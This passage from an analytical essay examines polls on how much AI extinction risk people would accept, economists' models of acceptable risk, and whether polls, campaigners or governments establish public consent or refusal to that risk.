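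The choice of options may also have increased support for caution. When SARA's researchers asked whether government should prioritize managing risks or driving innovation, 72% chose managing risks. In a January 2026 survey for the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, the most popular approach to regulation was a "balanced" one, but 69% chose strict rules when that option wasn't offered (Calabrese 2026, *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*). Given the option, some people who chose the 10-year delay might similarly have preferred a shorter one, or one that ended when AI passed safety tests.

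### What economists' models recommend

Economists have also calculated an acceptable risk for this trade-off from assumptions about what people value. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. In this model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because until then the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000).

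How long society should accept the risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start in either case.

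Jones also calculates the highest one-off risk worth taking, starting from a life expectancy of 100 years:

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption | Growth of 10% a year and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because someone who already has plenty gains little from having more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since they offset the risk of death directly. Placing more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk when AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% in Jones's example where AI also doubles lifespans.

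Jones's formula can also be applied to SARA's offer of 20 extra years of life, rather than 100. With γ at 2 and growth at its normal 2%, the value of the future is 7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.03 + *m*), where *m* is the share of people who die each year. This is 325 when people live for 100 years and 355.7 when they live for 120, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/355.7, or 8.6%, without counting any benefit from solving climate change. Half of SARA's respondents refused a risk less than an eighth as large.

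One reason for the gap may be that Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges this assumption. Many people think extinction is worse, and a model that counted it as worse would give a lower limit. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

A later estimate by the same economist, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), looks more cautious, though not under all assumptions. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. Averaged over millions of simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending on reducing the risk is 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations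 it is zero because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

But a large enough reward can justify taking a risk that people would pay a lot to avoid. At $250,000 a year, 20 extra years of life are worth $5 million before discounting, which is 50 times the $100,000. The 2025 estimate is therefore no reason to refuse SARA's offer.

These dollar values come largely from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, warned in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that standard economic tools work better for marginal changes than for unlikely events of enormous scale. People who would take a slightly more dangerous job for a little extra pay may not accept a risk to everyone for any amount of money.

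### Which benefits people want

Americans' answers on the benefits partly match Jones's model. In a series of informal online polls that began in early 2025, with a few hundred people per question, 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, and 14% said they wouldn't. Only 39% thought it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much after inflation. The first question asked what respondents would choose for themselves, while the second asked what would be good for everyone, so the benefit isn't the only difference between them. Still, an offer of longer life may persuade more people to accept a risk than an offer of wealth would.

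In the same series, 6% of respondents thought it was a good idea to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all intellectual tasks, and 75% thought it was a bad idea. Respondents weren't told that superintelligence might let people live forever, so these answers don't show how many would refuse that trade. Support doubled to 12% when the question was about AI that improves itself, which many researchers consider a route to superintelligence.

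### How reliable the answers are

To answer trade-off questions, people must judge how bad extinction would be, and their judgments change with what they have just read. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people whether they saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of humanity, or between one that kills 80% and one that kills everyone. Someone who cares mainly about the loss of humanity's future should choose the second, because survivors could rebuild after the smaller disaster.

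"The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Among people who ranked them in that order from best to worst, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. A reminder to consider the long-term consequences raised these shares to 50% and 39%. When participants were told that humanity, if it survived, would have a future without war, crime or depression, the shares reached 77% and 67%.

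SARA's question described what people would gain from AI. If it had also described what later generations would lose, more people could well have refused. A more glowing account of AI's benefits might not reduce refusals much, because people would have more to lose in a future that sounds better.

Many people also struggle with the arithmetic of such risks. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, had Americans divide an imaginary $100 million among three threats to humanity. Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the three separate chances. If the chances of surviving two threats are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is only 3.2%. Participants spread the money too evenly and spent too little on the threats that humanity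 was least likely to survive.

SARA asked about one risk at a time, so this mistake wouldn't affect its results. But in the first Princeton experiment, only 783 of the 1,199 people recruited completed the task and passed an attention check. Pollsters who ask about a 1% or 0.5% risk can't assume that every respondent understands the numbers.

The limit people give also changes easily with what they consider first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% in a second group that had first considered a threat to a city of one million people. Yet the two groups gave preventing extinction about the same priority when they weighed it against healthcare,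 education and other causes.

In an earlier survey by the same team, the median threshold was 30%, which seems hard to reconcile with refusing a 1% risk for 20 more years of life. People may think creating a new danger is worse than neglecting an existing one, and taking money from hospitals is a different sacrifice from giving up a benefit they have never had. But if asking one question beforehand can halve a threshold, SARA's 1% figure may shift just as easily, and the share who refuse could change substantially even if people care about extinction as much as before.

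## Do the polls show that the public has refused consent?

Campaigners who want to slow or stop AI often argue that the public never agreed to the risk, and they cite polls as evidence. Stated in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Nobody may expose people to a risk of death unless they accept it, or a body entitled to decide for them accepts it.
2. Polls show that most people do not accept the risk from advanced AI.
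3. No body entitled to decide has accepted it for them.

If all three are true, AI developers lack permission to impose the risk.

### How campaigners use the polls

Groups that commission or collect polls usually make a political version of the argument. The Future of Life Institute concluded from its 2025 survey that Americans were not "bought in" to the way companies are developing AI, and that policymakers had "a clear mandate" to be cautious. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute says in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* that its mission is to convey how Americans feel about AI and press lawmakers to act. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* says voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's development, which goes well beyond CBS News's finding that Americans want to slow it but not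 stop it. These groups are telling politicians how to represent voters, and their advice would be much the same if AI posed no risk to anyone's life.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of acting without the public's "permission or consent". It compares them to a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The essay predicts that the public would probably vote to end the enterprise if it could. It cites polls on approval of AI, such as a Glassdoor survey in which the share of US employees with a favourable view fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%.

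PauseAI campaigns for a global halt to the most advanced AI research. It says that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, "requires all of us to allow these companies to gamble with our future". Vox reporter Sigal Samuel argues that most Americans don't want AGI and quotes an old Roman maxim that what touches all should be decided by all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the argument for the ban, that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules when humanity's future is at stake.

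### When a risk needs consent

Taken literally, the first premise would forbid most of ordinary life. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the example of lighting a gas stove, which exposes the neighbours to a tiny risk of death in an explosion. Nobody thinks the cook must ask them first. Driving is a more serious example because it puts pedestrians at risk. If everyone could veto every risk, people could do almost nothing, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

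Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it on someone no longer violates their rights. *Risk Ethics* treats this question as the central difficulty for rights-based theories. Utilitarians avoid it by adding up everyone's gains and losses. But they then see no moral difference between taking a risk for your own benefit and exposing someone else to the same risk for your benefit, while most people think there is a large one.

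Limiting the consent requirement to large risks wouldn't be enough to separate AI from driving. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so someone who lived for 80 years at that rate would have about a 1% chance of dying in a crash. Half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused that level of risk from AI. A better distinction is how much of the risk each party creates. Even if a driver were to blame for every death, the average American driver would cause about one death every 6,000 years. A company that created a 1% risk of extinction would cause 80 million expected deaths.

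The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists the moral force of consent among the open questions in *Risk* (2013), and he proposed a different test in an earlier paper. Under that test, everyone has a right not to face risks that others create, unless the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving arguably passes, because drivers need licences and insurance, and people who never drive still eat food that arrives by road. Advanced AI does worse on regulation. Casar complains in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026) that it is "less regulated than the average food truck". It may also do worse on shared benefit, since only 24% of Americans told Pew that AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them. If governments regulated AI strictly and spread its gains widely, developers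 might meet Hansson's test without getting everyone's consent.

Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), asks whether a risk can be justified to each person who bears it, given that person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick thinks doctors may use the second vaccine, even though about 1,000 children will die, because it gives every child better prospects.

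Some people could find AI a good bet by this standard. Someone with 10 years left who would gain another 20 should accept a risk of up to two in three if she cares only about the length of her own life. For the same gain, a teenager with 65 years left should accept up to about 24%. But someone who would gain only better software should accept almost none, and the risk has to be justifiable to that person too. The comparison also depends on the alternatives. No safer vaccine is coming in Frick's example, whereas a slower approach to AI might be available.

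*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) suggests that part of the puzzle comes from the idea of risk, which can refer either to how probable a harm is or to whether it would be abnormal. When a careful driver kills a pedestrian, something has usually gone wrong, such as a brake failure. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks that existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of AI's current path (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). If he is right, catastrophe would be the expected result, and the comparison with careful driving fails. People who believe a catastrophe would take a bizarre malfunction can still make the comparison.

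The first premise is therefore too broad, but it is plausible when a few companies create a large risk under little regulation and the benefits to the people exposed are uncertain.

### Whether the answers amount to a refusal

The polls only indirectly support the claim that most people refuse the risk. Only about half of SARA's respondents refused its trade-off, and the large majorities come from questions about pace or policy. One of the results closest to a refusal comes from a September 2026 poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders and Casar bill, conducted by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. But respondents could only support or oppose the bill, and in an earlier survey, support for a temporary ban fell by two-thirds when voters could choose guardrails instead.

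Critics object that most respondents know little about AI. In medicine, a surgeon needs a patient's informed agreement before operating, but a competent patient's refusal counts even if the patient doesn't understand the operation. If developers need the public's consent, the public's ignorance is a reason to doubt that they have it. But that ignorance also weakens the claim that people have considered the exchange and rejected it, since they might change their minds if they learned more.

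There is little evidence about which way they would change. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event, saying how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

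The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%, but 61% of people stayed in the same range. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they started out far more worried than AI researchers, whose median estimate in a 2023 survey was 5%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with him. The study's questions also didn't cover AI's benefits or what risk people would accept. The study is some evidence that newcomers become more worried when they hear the case for extinction risk, but they might also become more willing to take the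 risk if they heard an equally good case for the benefits.

#### Low salience

Warning people about extinction is also a poor way to get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI to find which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four random messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

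The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, and the existential risk messages might have done better with different wording. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that people avoid reminders of death. If so, a low score could reflect discomfort instead of indifference, but their test can't distinguish the two.

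People can refuse a risk they rarely think about. Most tenants rarely think about whether their landlord will let strangers into their home, but they have not agreed to it. Low salience matters more for politics than for consent. The same team surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that they ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. The team argues that when voters don't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. Campaigners can try to make AI a higher priority for voters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments with 10,800 British and American participants in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

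#### Everyday use

The last objection is that people keep using AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in the Yahoo/YouGov survey where 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Economists often trust what people do more than what they say, and on this view millions of users have shown that they accept the risk.

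Samuel replies that consent has to be informed and free, and that many people use AI because they fear falling behind at work. People can also want a chatbot without wanting AGI. And if one person stopped using chatbots, her risk of extinction would hardly change, so her choice to use them is almost no evidence of how much risk she would accept for the benefit. She can't opt out of the extinction risk by giving up chatbots. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London who co-wrote *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, says that meaningful consent includes being able to opt out where it matters.

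People can want to use a technology and also want governments to regulate it strictly, as an experiment on human enhancement found. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 5,556 Americans a description of an implant or gene therapy, randomly varying its purpose, its side effects and whether children would inherit the change. About 53% said they would use the technology. Strict regulation was the most popular policy (44%), followed by moderate regulation (32%), and most of the people who would use the technology still wanted strict rules. By analogy, people who use chatbots heavily may also want much tighter control over the companies that make them.

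The experiment also complicates the campaigners' case. When the technology promised better health or productivity, about 28% of respondents refused it however large the benefit. Most people who would never use it did not want to forbid others from using it, and only about 6% of the whole sample favoured prohibition. Personal refusal is therefore weak evidence of support for a ban. The analogy with AI is limited, though, because a neighbour's brain implant poses little risk to someone who refuses one, while the risk of extinction falls on everyone.

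### Whether governments have accepted the risk

Elected governments know what AI companies are trying to build and allow them to continue. A defender of the companies can say that this is how democracies accept risks. Voters choose representatives, who weigh the danger against economic growth and the possibility that China will build superintelligence first. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that democracies should use AI to resist autocracies.

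The campaigners answer that inaction is not a decision. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Congress had done little to rein in the industry and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Congress's inaction comes close to accepting the risk for the public only if members held back because they thought the risk worth taking. They may instead have been unable to agree on a law or had other priorities.

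Some officials don't believe there is much risk to accept. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, dismissed existential risk, and that David Sacks, its AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Officials who think the risk is imaginary have not weighed a 5% chance of extinction and judged it worthwhile. But governments often bind citizens by decisions based on mistakes. If a government examined the evidence, concluded that the risk was negligible and formally let development proceed, it would have authorised that development even if its conclusion was wrong.

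In most legal systems, people may do whatever no law forbids. This works well when courts can punish the guilty and compensate victims afterwards, which nobody could do after extinction. Governments require approval before a company sells a new drug or starts a nuclear reactor partly because remedies after the harm can be inadequate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI. If that is right, a government that does nothing is failing in its duty, and developers can't treat its inaction as permission. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says that technologists now set the acceptable level of risk without democratic deliberation.

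The Sanders and Casar bill would force a decision. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress debated the risk and voted the bill down, that would be much closer to authorising the risk than its current silence is.

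Americans might not choose Congress to decide the course of advanced AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine it, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a close second. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig notes that OpenAI never did this.

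### Outvoted people, patients and other countries

Even a clear majority in favour would not show that everyone had consented. Suppose a perfect worldwide poll found that 70% of people would accept a 1% risk of extinction. The other 30%, about 2.4 billion people, would have refused a risk they would still have to bear. If every person's consent is necessary, one sincere refusal means the public has not consented, however large the majority. Under majority rule, somebody has to decide who votes and on what question. Campaigners who cite a majority as proof that the public has refused consent are mixing these two standards.

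If any one person's refusal could block AI development, it could also block a pause, because the people AI might have saved have not agreed to wait. Neither would then be allowed. *The perpetual technological cage* suggests that some risk in building superintelligence might be acceptable if it benefited all humanity.

Supporters of a pause can reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them. That works for a company that decides to wait, but a legal ban also stops other people from developing a cure, even if they would gladly take the risk. However, governments are normally entitled to stop people from seeking a cure in ways that endanger others. Few would object if the police stopped a dying chemist from mixing an experimental drug that might blow up the street, though they might if the danger were tiny and the drug could save thousands. The case for a pause therefore still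 depends on weighing the risk against the lives at stake.

Most of the people at risk live outside the countries with the best polling. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and Australians about 0.3%, so their answers can't show what most of humanity would accept. The same limit applies to governments, since Congress can authorise a risk to Americans, but people in India and Nigeria did not elect it.

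### Actual consent, hypothetical consent and democratic authorisation

People give actual consent when they agree to something. To claim hypothetical consent is to say that they would agree if they were informed and rational. Democratic authorisation comes from a body with the right to decide, through a procedure that also binds those who disagree.

Polls can show that actual consent is not universal, and the 30% of Americans who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI are enough to show this. But polls can't provide consent. Even someone who tells a pollster she would accept a 1% risk has not given any company permission to impose it, since she was expressing an opinion and may not have known that anyone would treat it as agreement.

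Developers could instead appeal to hypothetical consent and argue that people would accept the risk if they understood what AI could do for them. Polls can test this in part. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, in which respondents did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. That makes it harder to assume that a fuller account of the benefits would win people over. A better test would give respondents balanced evidence about both risks and benefits, then ask what exchange they would accept. Even a favourable result would be an odd basis for permission, because surgeons rely on hypothetical consent when an unconscious patient can't be asked, whereas most of the people exposed to AI's risks can be.

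Polls have an advisory role in democratic authorisation. Daniel Colson of AIPI told Samuel that policymakers should ask voters what direction they want society to go in, but shouldn't take the details of policy from them. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI, and legislators can use polls to learn how voters would answer. Legislators may still disagree with voters, and unlike poll respondents, they have to answer for the decision at the next election.

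A citizens' assembly could give better advice than a poll because its members, usually chosen by lot, hear from experts and discuss the question before answering it. In February 2026 PauseAI (2026) and other groups ended a march in London with a gathering modelled on one. A spokesperson for Pull the Plug, another organiser, complained that politicians were giving AI power over people's lives and "we didn't get any say in it". The marchers were not a random sample of the public, but a government could convene an assembly that was. Its verdict would be good evidence of what informed citizens would accept, but it would bind developers only if a legislature made it law.
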